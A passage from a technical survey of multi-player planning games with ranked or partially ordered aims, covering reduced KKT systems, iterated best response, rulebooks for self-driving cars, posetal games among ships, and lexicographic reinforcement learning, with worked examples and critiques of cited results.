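For a vehicle that plans ten steps ahead, with six variables, four equations of motion and two lane boundaries per step, the full system has 1,440 unknowns at four priority levels and the reduced system has 780. At six levels, they have 7,040 and 1,620. Kinked costs, such as the excess over a speed limit, add variables and constraints to both systems.

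Dropping conditions can't exclude a point that satisfied all of them, but it also removes their multipliers from the remaining equations. The proof handles this change by working outwards from level 1. It takes a solution of the full system, keeps the moves and the multipliers of the surviving conditions, and shows that the reduced conditions hold at the same moves. Every local equilibrium that satisfies the full system therefore satisfies the reduced one. Whether an equilibrium satisfies the full system still depends on regularity assumptions, which complementarity constraints make harder to satisfy.

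### When the smaller system is exact

The reduced system may also accept points that the full one rejects. A theorem rules this out under three conditions:

- Every cost is quadratic, and convex in each player's moves taken separately.
- The constraints are linear, and those that hold with equality at a solution are independent of each other.
- Every inequality constraint that holds with equality at a solution has a positive multiplier at level 1.

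The two systems then have the same solutions in terms of moves, though the multipliers may differ.

The third condition is restrictive because it requires the most important aim itself to push the solution against the constraint. For the driver who would like to drive at 60 under a speed limit of 50, level 2 pushes the speed up to the limit. The constraint s − v + 50 ≥ 0 then holds with equality while its level 1 multiplier is zero. The reduced system still gives v = 50, but the theorem does not cover this case. The same happens whenever a less important aim pushes the solution against a constraint and the most important aim does not, which is common when costs are flat.

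### A spurious solution

With costs that are not quadratic, the reduced system can go badly wrong even for a single player without constraints. Suppose a driver chooses an offset x from the centre of the lane, with negative values to the left, and a speed y. The three costs, most important first, are

½x²(1 + y²), x, and (y − 3)².

The driver's first priority is to stay in the centre, which matters more at high speed. The second is to be as far left as possible, and the third is to drive at speed 3. Level 1 fixes the position at x = 0 but leaves the speed y free. Level 2 then has no effect, because the position is already fixed. Level 3 sets y = 3.

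At x = 0, the level 2 condition is 1 − (1 + y²)p = 0, where p is the multiplier for the slope of the level 1 cost. At level 3, this condition is a constraint with its own multiplier, r. Stationarity with respect to y gives

2(y − 3) + 2ypr = 0.

The full system also requires stationarity with respect to the inherited multiplier p, which gives (1 + y²)r = 0. So r is zero and y is 3.

The reduced system omits that last equation, so r is free. For every y except 0, some value of r satisfies the remaining equation, and other multipliers can be chosen to satisfy the equation for x. At y = 1, for example, p = ½ and r = 4 give −4 + 4 = 0. This solution of the reduced system is spurious because the driver could improve level 3 by speeding up, without worsening the other levels.

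The term 2ypr comes from the third derivative of the level 1 cost. For a quadratic cost this derivative is zero, which is why the proof of equivalence works in that case. For other costs, the inherited multipliers affect the coefficients of later equations, and those multipliers can differ between the two systems. If the only constraints are linear equalities, this first happens at the third level.

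The second-order test for local equilibria would not certify y = 1, because it also requires stationarity with respect to the inherited multipliers. But the test requires the curvature of each level's Lagrangian, which is the cost combined with the constraints and their multipliers, to be non-negative in a set of directions, both at the solution and at points along those directions. Checking this is hard even for one player with one level. If some level has a strict local minimum, the less important levels need no test, but they also have no influence on the outcome. The test is only sufficient, so a point that fails it may still be an equilibrium.

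### The interior-point solver

The experiments with the reduced system use an interior-point method. It gives every inequality constraint a slack variable, which measures the distance from the limit and must stay positive. It requires the product of each slack and its multiplier to equal a small number ρ instead of zero. It solves these equations by Newton's method, then reduces ρ and solves them again, starting from the solution just found.

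At six levels, the four-player system has 880 unknowns but only 300 equations. Many Newton steps therefore satisfy the linearised equations, and the solver takes the shortest. Under suitable assumptions, the method converges quadratically once it is close enough to a solution, so the error after each step is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it. The gap between the solution for a given ρ and an exact solution is at most proportional to ρ.

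These results assume that the equations for each ρ have a solution. They have none for the driver who wants to go at 60, because level 1 requires the multiplier p of the speed constraint to be zero, while the solver requires p times a slack to equal ρ. The relaxation in the original nested method avoids this conflict because it only requires the products to add up to at most σ. One of the convergence experiments also avoids it by using only constraints in directions on which the costs depend, but a designer with flat costs at level 1 can't rely on that.

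### Solve times by level

The main experiment compares the two systems on four-player games of the kind counted above. The same interior-point method solved both, so the differences come from the equations. Each entry is an average over 100 random instances, excluding the fastest and slowest 2.5%. In the last two columns, the least important cost is a fourth power and the others are quadratic.

| Levels | Unknowns, full | Unknowns, reduced | Quadratic, full | Quadratic, reduced | Fourth power, full | Fourth power, reduced |
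|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 136 | 128 | 0.07 s | 0.05 s | 0.19 s | 0.08 s |
| 3 | 304 | 244 | 0.34 s | 0.17 s | 1.11 s | 0.53 s |
| 4 | 672 | 408 | 2.32 s | 0.32 s | 5.09 s | 0.54 s |
| 5 | 1,472 | 620 | failed | 0.60 s | failed | 0.96 s |
| 6 | 3,200 | 880 | failed | 1.19 s | failed | 1.79 s |

With two levels and quadratic costs, the difference in time between the full and reduced systems is smaller than the spread between instances. With four levels, the reduced system is about seven times as fast for quadratic costs and nine times as fast for the others. With more than four levels, the full system failed. In the fourth-power games, the software could no longer compile the equations, so it never began solving them. The reduced system's times vary a lot. At six levels in the last column, the standard deviation is 3.01 seconds, which is more than the average.

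The experiment is more informative about speed than about the usefulness of deep rankings. The equality constraints leave each player seven free directions, and each random quadratic cost normally fixes two of them, so no freedom remains after four levels and the fifth and sixth cannot change the solution.

A separate comparison looked for spurious solutions in 100 random games, each with two players, four variables per player, three priority levels and nonlinear constraints. The two systems gave nearly identical moves. This is encouraging, but the choice of costs made spurious solutions less likely. The higher-priority costs had the form eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ, where t is a random linear combination of the moves. Such a cost is lowest at t = 0, where its third derivative is zero. The term that causes spurious solutions was therefore absent at the solution unless a constraint kept the players away from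 t = 0.

### One player and one level at a time

Iterated best response replaces the joint system with many small problems. *Smooth Game Theory* (Fridovich-Keil, 2024) gives an example with two players whose costs are x₁² + x₁(x₂ − 1) and x₂² + x₂(x₁ + 1). Their best replies are x₁ = (1 − x₂)/2 and x₂ = −(1 + x₁)/2. If both start at zero and player 1 replies first, x₁ takes the values 1/2, 7/8, 31/32 and so on. The choices approach the equilibrium x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1.

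De las Heras Molins and colleagues adapted this method into lexicographic iterated best response over time, which handles ranked aims and vehicles that replan as they drive.

1. Take every vehicle's last plan, remove the part it has already driven, and fill the end with either no action or a repeat of the last one. Starting from the measured positions, this gives a first prediction of where everyone will go.
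2. Hold the other plans fixed and solve the first player's levels in sequence, with a constraint that preserves each recorded best value.
3. Do the same for the next player, using the plans just updated, until every player has replied once. This is one sweep.
4. Start another sweep unless the plans have almost stopped improving or the number of sweeps has reached a limit.
5. Carry out the first part of the plans, measure the new positions and return to step 1.

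The recorded best values stay valid while a player works through the levels because no other player moves. The next sweep recalculates them. Each extra level adds one small problem per player to every sweep, so a game with three players and three levels requires solving nine problems per sweep.

The recorded constraints can still cause numerical trouble. Suppose the level 1 cost is the squared excess of v over a limit of 50, and the level 2 cost is lowest at v = 60. The best level 1 value is zero, so the constraint at level 2 is max(0, v − 50)² ≤ 0. The left-hand side has zero slope at v = 50, so no multiplier can balance the slope of the level 2 cost, and the KKT conditions fail at the correct answer. The unsquared cost max(0, v − 50), rewritten with an extra variable, doesn't have this problem.

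De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that the players' problems can be solved in parallel. This saves time but can produce plans that collide, because two drivers may each reply to the other's old plan by moving into the same gap. When players reply one after another, each new plan keeps the required distance from the plans already updated, so a sweep in which every reply is feasible ends with plans that don't collide.

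### From 45 minutes to a third of a second

In the timing experiment, an ambulance overtook two cars in parallel lanes, with 20 random variations of the starting positions and speeds. The comparison method was the original nested solver, adapted for replanning. De las Heras Molins and colleagues chose traffic in a single direction because both methods can usually solve it. Every run used one processor core.

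| Method | Time, two levels | Change at next sweep, two levels | Time, three levels | Change at next sweep, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested system | 44.51 s | – | 2,676 s | – |
| 1 sweep | 0.36 s | 0.000328 | 0.32 s | 0.000545 |
| 2 sweeps | 0.59 s | 0.000012 | 0.63 s | 0.000066 |
| 10 sweeps | 2.67 s | 0.000002 | 2.32 s | 0.000030 |
| 20 sweeps | 5.40 s | 0.000001 | 4.55 s | 0.000085 |
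| 1,000 sweeps | 269.4 s | 0.000002 | 273.27 s | 0.000041 |

With three levels, one sweep is more than 8,000 times as fast as the nested system. Adding the third level made the nested solver 60 times slower, although by the formula above a third level can at most triple the number of unknowns. It made no clear difference to the speed of best response. These times exclude compilation, which rose from 1.50 to 9.37 seconds for the nested system and from 0.75 to 1.10 seconds for best response.

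These figures do not show which of the two newer methods is faster. The interior-point solver took 0.34 seconds on the full nested system with three levels, but the test games were small and random, with a handful of constraints. Vehicle models and solvers affect running time at least as much as the number of levels does.

The "change" columns give the distance between the plans after a given number of sweeps and the plans after one more. De las Heras Molins and colleagues use this measure because a game may have a continuum of equilibria, which leaves no single correct plan for comparison. A small change means the process has nearly stopped, but the plans may still be far from an equilibrium. Suppose each of two players wants to choose 0.999 times the other's number. The only equilibrium is for both to choose zero, but if they start at 1, a sweep changes each number by at most about 0.002.

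Even when the process has converged, its result may depend on where it started. In the simplified highway scene, the ambulance can drive at most 4 metres further than the car ahead. If the car's last plan was to drive 50 metres, the ambulance drives 54 and the car stays at 50. If the car's last plan was 56, the ambulance drives 60 and the car stays at 56. Both pairs are equilibria, and the next sweep changes neither. Starting from the previous plan therefore saves time, but it can also determine who gives way.

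### Does it converge?

De las Heras Molins and colleagues state that iterated best response converges to a Nash equilibrium under assumptions that hold for games of ordered preference, citing *Smooth Game Theory*, whose author also co-wrote their paper. But they also report that the method never converges on some problems in their experiments, and that they limit the number of sweeps to stop it in those cases.

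The book supports the second statement. Fridovich-Keil warns that the method does not always converge and gives a continuous counterpart of matching pennies, in which the replies jump between opposite extremes forever. An ordinary game is a game of ordered preference with one level, so convergence can't be guaranteed for ranked games in general. The book's convergence proof requires a single function that, whenever a player moves, changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. It also requires every best reply to be unique, and a strict ranking doesn't guarantee either condition.

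The plans' failure to settle does little harm in the overtaking scene. With three levels, the average change is no smaller after 1,000 sweeps than after ten, but even if one of the 20 runs accounted for all of it, that run's plans would move by less than 0.001 per sweep. The failure could matter more with oncoming traffic, where two drivers who keep swerving to avoid each other's last plan may alternate between left and right.

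### Guarantees and costs

| | Full nested system | Reduced system | Iterated best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of extra levels | unknowns more than double per level | unknowns grow with the square of the number of levels | one small problem per level, player and sweep |
| Status of the result | satisfies the first-order conditions of every level | satisfies part of those conditions | each plan was a best reply when computed |
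| Possible false results | points that are stationary but not minima | the same, plus spurious solutions | plans that later replies have made outdated |
| Typical failure | too large to build, or no convergence | no convergence | endless cycling |

With two levels, the full system is small enough that there is little reason to drop any of its conditions unless the plans must be ready in real time. With more levels, an engineer can combine the other two methods by solving the reduced system and then checking the result one player at a time. For each player, the engineer holds the other players' moves fixed, solves that player's levels from the highest priority down, and sees whether the player improves. In the lane example, this check moves the speed from 1 to 3, which shows that the reduced system's solution was spurious. For four players with six levels each, it requires solving only 24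 small problems. The check may miss an improvement if the solver finds only local minima, but it doesn't use the inherited multipliers. It would also show how much each player could still gain and at which level, which the "change" columns don't.

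## Aims that cannot all be ranked

Every player in the continuous games had a complete ranking of aims, but a designer may have good reason not to rank every aim. Suppose a swerving car endangers either a cyclist or a pedestrian. If the cyclist's safety ranks first, the smallest extra risk to the cyclist outweighs any risk to the pedestrian, and few people would defend that ranking or its reverse. Law and courtesy also conflict, though less seriously, when a driver must cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room.

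Regulators also leave some conflicting duties unranked. Under the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, a ship must keep its course and speed while another overtakes it, and must give way to a ship crossing from its right. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a ship can have both duties at once, and that the rules do not specify which one it should break.

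A partial order is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. For aims, this means that "at least as important as" is transitive, every aim is at least as important as itself, and no two different aims are equally important. Comparisons between outcomes have only the first two properties, because two different outcomes can be equally good.

When neither of two outcomes is better, they are either equally good, meaning each is at least as good as the other, or not comparable, meaning neither is. A program that confuses these cases can make errors with only three options. A driver might rank the risks to cyclists and to pedestrians above delay without ranking the two risks against each other.

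| Route | Risk to cyclists | Risk to pedestrians | Minutes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| R | 1 | 4 | 3 |

P is better than R because it is equally safe for cyclists and safer for pedestrians. Q is not comparable with either. If a program treats "not comparable" as a tie and breaks ties by delay, Q beats P and R beats Q. P still beats R, so the comparisons form a cycle. A program that checks P, Q and R in that order and keeps the best so far ends up with R, the only route the driver should have ruled out. With correct comparisons, P and Q both remain, and the program uses delay only to choose between routes with identical risks.

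### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy specified what its cars should do. A rule is a function that gives every possible course of events a violation score, which is zero if the car complies fully. The course of events includes the movements of all other road users.

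Censi and colleagues do not forbid any outcome outright, and their scores matter most when the car has to break a rule. If the score for speeding is only 0 or 1, slowing down does not improve the score of a car that has already exceeded the limit. They suggest scoring speeding by the time spent above the limit, or by that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

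A rulebook is a finite set of rules partially ordered by importance, in which rules may share a rank. Under a rulebook, trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x scores worse than y, x scores better on some more important rule.

In one of their examples, slightly shortened here, a car comes up behind an obstacle. The blockage rule is the most important, and the designer has not ranked lane keeping against clearance from the obstacle.

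| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: get stuck behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c: cross the lane boundary to pass | 0 | 1 | 0 |

- b is better than a, because it is better on blockage and no worse on the other two rules.
- c is better than a. It is worse on lane keeping, but blockage is more important and c is better there.
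- b and c are not comparable. b is worse on clearance, and the only more important rule is blockage, on which they tie. c is worse on lane keeping, and again only blockage could make up for it.

Suppose the designer now adds path length as the least important rule. Path b is shorter than c but still worse on clearance, so the two remain incomparable. Path length does decide between c and a wider detour with the same scores on the other three rules.

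Censi and colleagues prove that the resulting order on trajectories is always transitive, so the cycle of P, Q and R cannot occur. If the designer ranks all the rules, the order is lexicographic.

### Completing a rulebook

A planner needs to pick one trajectory, so someone eventually has to settle the comparisons that the rulebook leaves open. Censi and colleagues allow three operations for this. Each is a refinement, meaning that it preserves every strict preference between trajectories that the rulebook already implies.

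1. Add a priority between two unranked rules. Putting lane keeping above clearance makes b the best trajectory, and the reverse makes c the best.
2. Merge two rules of equal rank into a single score, such as a weighted sum or any other function that strictly increases with both scores.
3. Add a new rule below all the others.

Adding a rule anywhere else can overturn earlier decisions. For example, a new top-ranked rule against steering could make trajectory a the best in the table instead of the worst.

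Ranking two rules also excludes compromises. Suppose that b scores 0 on lane keeping and 2 on clearance, c scores 2 and 0, and a trajectory e between them scores 1 on each. No trajectory dominates another, but ranking lane keeping first selects b and ranking clearance first selects c. Adding the two scores makes all three tie, but adding their squares gives 2 for e and 4 for the others, which selects e. A designer who wants compromises therefore has to merge the rules.

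On a Renault Zoe test platform, the planner followed each of the two rankings when overtaking a stationary vehicle. It stayed in its lane and passed too close when lane keeping ranked above clearance, and crossed the lane boundary when the order was reversed.

Another experiment involved an unavoidable collision. In the planner's model of the scene, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. At the permitted braking rate of 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed almost 13 metres to stop, and the vehicles were slowly approaching. With one rule for all collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and the impact was slower. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that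 was driving the wrong way. Under this ranking, the car crashes harder to avoid blame, which is not obviously right. Censi and colleagues argue that regulations, not engineers, should settle priorities about safety and liability after a public debate.

In 2019, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rarely needed ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ordered groups.

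### Drivers with a shared first aim

A rulebook describes only one car, and when several cars follow rankings, a stable outcome may not exist, or the cars may not find it. *Urban Driving Games with Lexicographic Preferences and Socially Efficient Nash Equilibria* (Zanardi, Mion and colleagues, 2021) identifies a favourable case. All drivers share the first aim of not colliding with each other, and they rank personal costs, such as traffic violations and delay, below it. Each driver's personal costs depend only on that driver's own trajectory.

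Let C(x) be the shared collision cost of the joint plan x, and let pᵢ(xᵢ) be the personal cost of driver i. Consider the list

(C(x), p₁(x₁) + … + pₙ(xₙ)).

If driver i changes trajectory, the first entry changes as it does for driver i, and the second changes by the same amount as pᵢ. The change therefore improves driver i's outcome exactly when it makes the list lexicographically smaller. A function with this property is called a potential, and a game that has one is a potential game. A joint plan with the smallest possible list is a Nash equilibrium, so a single optimisation can find one. If each driver has finitely many trajectories, iterated best response must also stop, because the list can't keep getting smaller for ever.

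Suppose two cars meet at a one-lane bridge. Waiting delays car 1 by five seconds and car 2 by three, and they crash if both go. Either car waiting while the other goes is an equilibrium. The optimisation selects the equilibrium in which car 2 waits, with the list (0, 3), but best response can also stop at the one in which car 1 waits, with the list (0, 5).

In *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022) model drivers as competing for stretches of road at particular times, and bound how inefficient any equilibrium of this game can be. Computing a player's best response can be slow because it usually requires solving a non-convex problem. In *Multi-agent motion planning using differential games with lexicographic preferences*, Miller and Mitra introduce a class of games in which best responses are easier to compute.

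The potential argument fails if drivers assess the same crash differently, as a lorry driver and a cyclist might well do. It can also fail if a personal cost depends on other drivers, such as the discomfort of being followed too closely.

### Posetal games

*Posetal Games*, a 2022 paper by Zanardi and others, extends this approach to players whose aims form only a partially ordered set, or "poset". De las Heras Molins and colleagues note that these games have discrete choices.

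The usual definition of Nash equilibrium still applies, and switching to an incomparable outcome does not count as a gain. If a lone driver can choose between b and c, either choice is therefore an equilibrium. Games with many unranked pairs of outcomes tend to have many equilibria.

*Posetal Games* gives two sufficient conditions for an equilibrium without randomisation when every player has finitely many actions. Under certain conditions on the aims and their order, a posetal game is also a potential game, and best response then converges. For example, suppose that all players use the same partial order of rules, and that each rule has a single function of the joint plan that rises or falls with the score of whichever player changes action. Every improvement by a player then improves the list of these functions under the same partial order. Because that order is transitive, the players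 can never return to an earlier joint plan, and because there are finitely many plans, they must eventually stop changing actions.

Refining the players' preferences can remove equilibria but never add any. An action that is strictly better for a player under the original preferences is still strictly better under the refined ones, so every equilibrium of the refined game is also an equilibrium of the original game. Refinement can remove every equilibrium, as the added second aim did in matching pennies.

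*Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2024) describes a kind of converse that Sophie Bade proved in 2005. Under certain conditions, the equilibria of a game with incomplete preferences are exactly those of at least one game in which every player's preferences have been completed. An analyst could then find them all by solving ordinary games, but Kulkarni and colleagues consider the conditions too strong for the method to apply widely.

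### Legal duties among ships

Lercher and colleagues use refinement to separate what the law requires from each ship's own aims. A regulator writes a guideline, which is a partial order over general concerns. For the collision rules at sea, avoiding collisions ranks above the duties to give way and to keep course, which are not ranked against each other. In each encounter, a program scores every ship on its duties towards each of the others and derives the ship's partial order from the guideline. Duties of the same kind towards different ships remain unranked.

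The legal game includes only these legal aims. Its equilibria are the joint plans in which every ship breaks the law as little as possible, given what the others do. Each ship may then add private aims ranked below the legal ones, or rank duties that the law leaves unranked. These changes are refinements, so every equilibrium of the resulting game is also an equilibrium of the legal game. However, the resulting game may have no equilibrium.

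In one test, three ships approached each other in a triangle. Each had 41 possible trajectories and had to give way to one ship and keep course for the other. With only the legal aims, the game had 102 equilibria. Adding the aims of reaching the goal and taking a short route left 17. When one ship ranked giving way above keeping course, 11 remained, and when another chose the opposite ranking, 6 remained. In a version with a fishing vessel, the law's hierarchy of ship types reduced the number of equilibria under the legal aims from 92 to 50. It eliminated the 42 in which a motor vessel failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

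Lercher and colleagues solved seven encounters with two to four ships, and none of the selected equilibria included a collision. In the triangle, all three ships turned right, which broke their duties to keep course. An audit classified every violation as forced, meaning that the ship could not have reduced it without doing worse on a rule of higher or unranked priority. But every violation in a legal equilibrium is forced in this sense, because the ship would already have switched to any plan that improved one rule and worsened only less important ones. The audit can therefore explain a violation, but it is not independent evidence that the violation is acceptable. The more pairs of rules a regulator leaves unranked, the more violations count as forced.

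The ships also need to agree on an equilibrium without revealing their private aims. In "belief play", each ship computes the equilibria of a game that combines its own true preferences with cautious assumptions about the others, for example that they care only about the law, and then broadcasts these equilibria. A plan that appears in every ship's broadcast is a true equilibrium, because each ship has checked its own part of it. The ships pick whichever of these plans complies best overall.

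On the triangle, this took 159 messages. Best response with plans passed from ship to ship took about 11. It needs no information about the other ships' options or aims, but it may stop at a worse equilibrium. In the hardest four-ship encounter, 20 restarts found 8 of the 43 equilibria and narrowly missed the best one. Belief play found all 43, but it had to search every combination of trajectories, whose number grows exponentially with the number of ships.

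### Unranked goals in games on graphs

In posetal games, each player chooses a single action, but Kulkarni and colleagues study turn-based games on graphs, in which two players respond to each other's moves. Each goal is a temporal formula that a finite play either meets or misses. A play may meet several goals, as when a drone that prefers delivering package 1 to delivering only package 2 delivers both. An automaton records which goals the play has met, and a partial order on its states determines which results each player prefers. This representation is less general than the automata that compare two plays side by side, but the algorithm needs only the final state.

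Kulkarni and colleagues classify equilibria by how far the two players' preferences agree.

When all players have the same preferences, a play is an equilibrium if it ends in a result and they prefer no other reachable result. Kulkarni and colleagues also state the converse, that every equilibrium ends in such a result, but this is false. Suppose player 1 can either stop, which gives both players 1, or let player 2 choose between giving both 0 and giving both 2. If player 2 plans to choose 0, player 1 does best to stop. Player 2 then never gets to choose, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, although both would prefer 2.

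When two players have opposite preferences, each tries to guarantee a result of low rank. A player's rank 0 consists of the results to which that player prefers no other. Removing those and repeating the process gives rank 1, and so on. Kulkarni and colleagues state that if each player uses a strategy that guarantees the best rank they can, the two strategies always form an equilibrium. Their proof assumes that the two players' ranks add up to the same total for every result, as in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. But a result that is comparable with no other has rank 0 for both players, so the total can vary, and the theorem can then fail.

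When players' preferences partly agree, a player may need another's help to get a better result than it can guarantee alone. In one example on a 5 × 5 grid with a limit of ten time steps, drone A can always deliver package 1 first, which is its best result, while drone B can't deliver anything alone. B gets a poor result if A ignores it. If A is willing to help, B hands over package 2, and A delivers it after package 1. A does equally well in both cases, so both are equilibria, and which one to expect depends on whether A is willing to help.

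If both players need help, Kulkarni and colleagues look for equilibria among the Pareto-efficient outcomes. A Pareto-efficient outcome may not be an equilibrium, because a player may gain by breaking a mutually beneficial deal. For example, a drone that has received a package might do better by not helping in return.

These problems affect the classification more than they affect the claim that an equilibrium always exists. With a time limit, the games are finite and turn-based, so preferences without cycles are enough to guarantee an equilibrium.

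### Undominated strategies when chance plays a part

If chance affects the moves, a pair of strategies leads to a set of possible results. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2025) compares these sets by their worst results. A result is among the worst if the set contains nothing less preferred than it. One set dominates another if some worst result of the first is better than some worst result of the second, and no worst result of the second is better than any worst result of the first. A strategy is undominated if, whatever the opponent does, no other strategy would give the player a set that dominates the one it gives.

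This standard is very cautious because it ignores how likely each result is. If a crash is the worst result, a strategy that crashes once in a million games is no better than one that crashes in half of its games.

The algorithm looks for the lowest rank k such that the player can reach a result of rank k or better with probability 1. Its running time is quadratic in the size of the game and linear in the number of ranks. It avoids the much harder problem of finding every achievable combination of probabilities for unranked aims.

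In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiment, a drone had ten rounds to deliver packages while an opponent tried to stop it, and each move missed its intended cell with probability 0.2. From three starting cells, the drone could not be sure of delivering anything. They report that it could guarantee a result of rank 0 from every other permitted cell. This is hard to reconcile with the deadline, since the drone seems to have a small chance of missing until time runs out.

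Ranks also lose information that matters for dominance. Suppose a drone serves one of two customers, chosen by chance, and the designer refuses to rank the customers. For each customer, delivery on time has rank 0 and late delivery has rank 1. The drone can choose to reach customer 1 on time or late, but it can only reach customer 2 late. The worst possible rank is 1 whatever the drone does, so the algorithm may return a strategy that is needlessly late for customer 1. Being on time for customer 1 dominates that strategy, which contradicts the theorem that the algorithm always returns an undominated one. Recomputing the best guaranteed rank after chance has picked the customer would correct the mistake in this example, because the drone can then guarantee rank 0 for customer 1.

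## Learning a strategy under ranked rewards

The methods described so far need a model of the game, including the probability that a drone misses its intended cell. Without such a model, a program can still find a strategy by reinforcement learning. The program, called an agent, acts, observes the next state and a reward, and gradually learns to favour actions that lead to more reward. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so the agent tries to maximize it. An agent with ranked aims receives one reward per priority level.

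Most of the theory concerns a single agent in a Markov decision process with unknown probabilities. The agent multiplies a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning keeps an estimate of every Q(s, a) and, after each step, replaces it with

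(1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α is a small learning rate and the maximum is over the next actions a′.

In principle, ranked rewards fit this framework well. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with discounting, some strategy that assigns one fixed action to each state is lexicographically optimal from every starting state. Under a hard cap, the best strategy may have to randomize. Suppose a driver must keep the average risk at or below 3 and has two routes, one with a risk of 1 and a delay of 12 minutes, the other with a risk of 5 and a delay of 5 minutes. The driver does best by tossing a coin to choose the route. The proof for ranked rewards uses the true Q-values, however, and a learner only has estimates.

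### Why exact ties disappear

Suppose a courier has two routes, A and B, and each is safe with probability 0.9. The courier's level 1 aim is to arrive safely, and the level 2 aim is to arrive quickly. A takes 12 minutes and B takes 6, so the courier should choose B.

After 100 trials of each route, the courier may have arrived safely 91 times on A and 89 times on B. The estimates are 0.91 and 0.89, so under a strict comparison the courier chooses A without considering level 2. With a tolerance of 0.05, both routes count as equally safe, so the courier compares them on level 2 and correctly takes B.

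More data doesn't help the strict comparison. After 100 trials per route, the estimates tie exactly about 9% of the time, and the courier wrongly picks A about 45% of the time. After 10,000 trials, the estimates tie about 1% of the time, and the courier picks A almost half the time. With the tolerance, the courier picks A about 10% of the time after 100 trials and less than 0.01% of the time after 1,000. However, the courier would then also ignore a real difference in safety of 0.04.

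### Filtering actions level by level

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) adds a tolerance τ to Q-learning. The agent keeps a separate table Qᵢ for each level i.

1. With a small probability, the agent tries a random action. This probability falls to zero, but slowly enough for the agent to keep trying everything.
2. Otherwise, it keeps only the actions whose Q₁ is within τ of the best.
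3. Among these, it keeps the actions whose Q₂ is within τ of the best remaining one, and so on down the ranking. It picks at random from those left at the end.
4. It then updates every table. For Qᵢ, the maximum covers only next actions that pass the filters of the more important levels. Otherwise Q₂ would count on future moves that level 1 rules out.

An algorithm that Gábor and others published in 1998 is the special case τ = 0.

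For finitely many states and actions, Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent converges to a lexicographically optimal strategy if τ is positive but smaller than every difference between the Q-values of two actions in the same state. Read literally, this condition excludes exact ties, which are the only cases where a lower level matters. They presumably meant every non-zero difference, and the proof also works under that condition. The agent can't know the right τ in advance. Shrinking τ over time may also fail, because if τ shrinks faster than the estimates settle, the agent may keep excluding one of two tied actions.

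For any fixed τ, the eventual loss is at most τ/(1 − γ) at levels 1 and 2. With γ = 0.99, this loss can reach 100τ, since the agent may give up a little at every step. Levels 3 and below have no such limit, because a slightly different choice at level 2 can have any effect on them.

The ambulance at the depot shows how serious this can be. It can wait or cross a toll bridge to the hospital, and it ranks arriving above avoiding the bridge. If arriving earns 1 at level 1 and γ is 0.99, leaving now is worth 0.99 and leaving one turn later is worth 0.9801, a difference of 0.0099. With τ = 0.005, waiting fails the filter and the ambulance leaves. With τ = 0.02, waiting passes the filter and is better at level 2, so the ambulance waits forever. It loses the whole 0.99, which is still within the guaranteed limit of 2.

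### Holding earlier levels with multipliers

The filter has to compare every action, which is impractical for continuous choices such as a steering angle. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the parameters θ of a strategy in the direction that raises the expected reward. Let K₁(θ) and K₂(θ) be the expected rewards at the two levels, and let k₁ be the value of K₁ the agent has already reached. Skalse and colleagues maximise K₂(θ) subject to K₁(θ) ≥ k₁ − τ.

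The agent does this by increasing K₂(θ) + λK₁(θ), where λ is a multiplier that it updates as it learns:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(k₁ − τ − K₁(θ))),

with η as the step size. The multiplier grows while level 1 is below its limit and shrinks otherwise. In effect, the agent maximises a weighted sum but learns the weight. It trains all levels together, with slower updates for less important ones, so that each level sees the levels above it as nearly settled.

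The ranked version is guaranteed to find a local lexicographic optimum, up to some error, if the method it builds on is guaranteed to find a local optimum for a single reward, also up to some error.

### What the experiments found

On random decision processes with 256 or 512 states, learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards. Skalse and colleagues also compared their methods with three constrained-learning algorithms on simulated tasks, with safety at level 1 and performance at level 2.

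- When balancing a pole on a cart that had to stay in a safe region, the filtering method earned the most reward of the methods that learned to be safe.
- On a grid with unsafe squares, the filtering method was the safest but earned nothing. The two multiplier methods earned the most and were about as safe as two of the constrained algorithms.
- At a junction with dense traffic, every method collided about as often as an agent that acted at random, but still learned to earn more reward for reaching the destination.

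Skalse and colleagues describe the last result as failing gracefully. A designer who ranked safety first might disagree, because the car got better at crossing the junction without learning to avoid collisions.

The methods also give no guarantee of safety during training, when the agent tries random actions. One remedy is to block or replace unsafe actions before the agent carries them out, which requires a way to recognise them in advance. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that with this remedy, safety can take priority while the agent is still learning.

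### Newer methods and several learners

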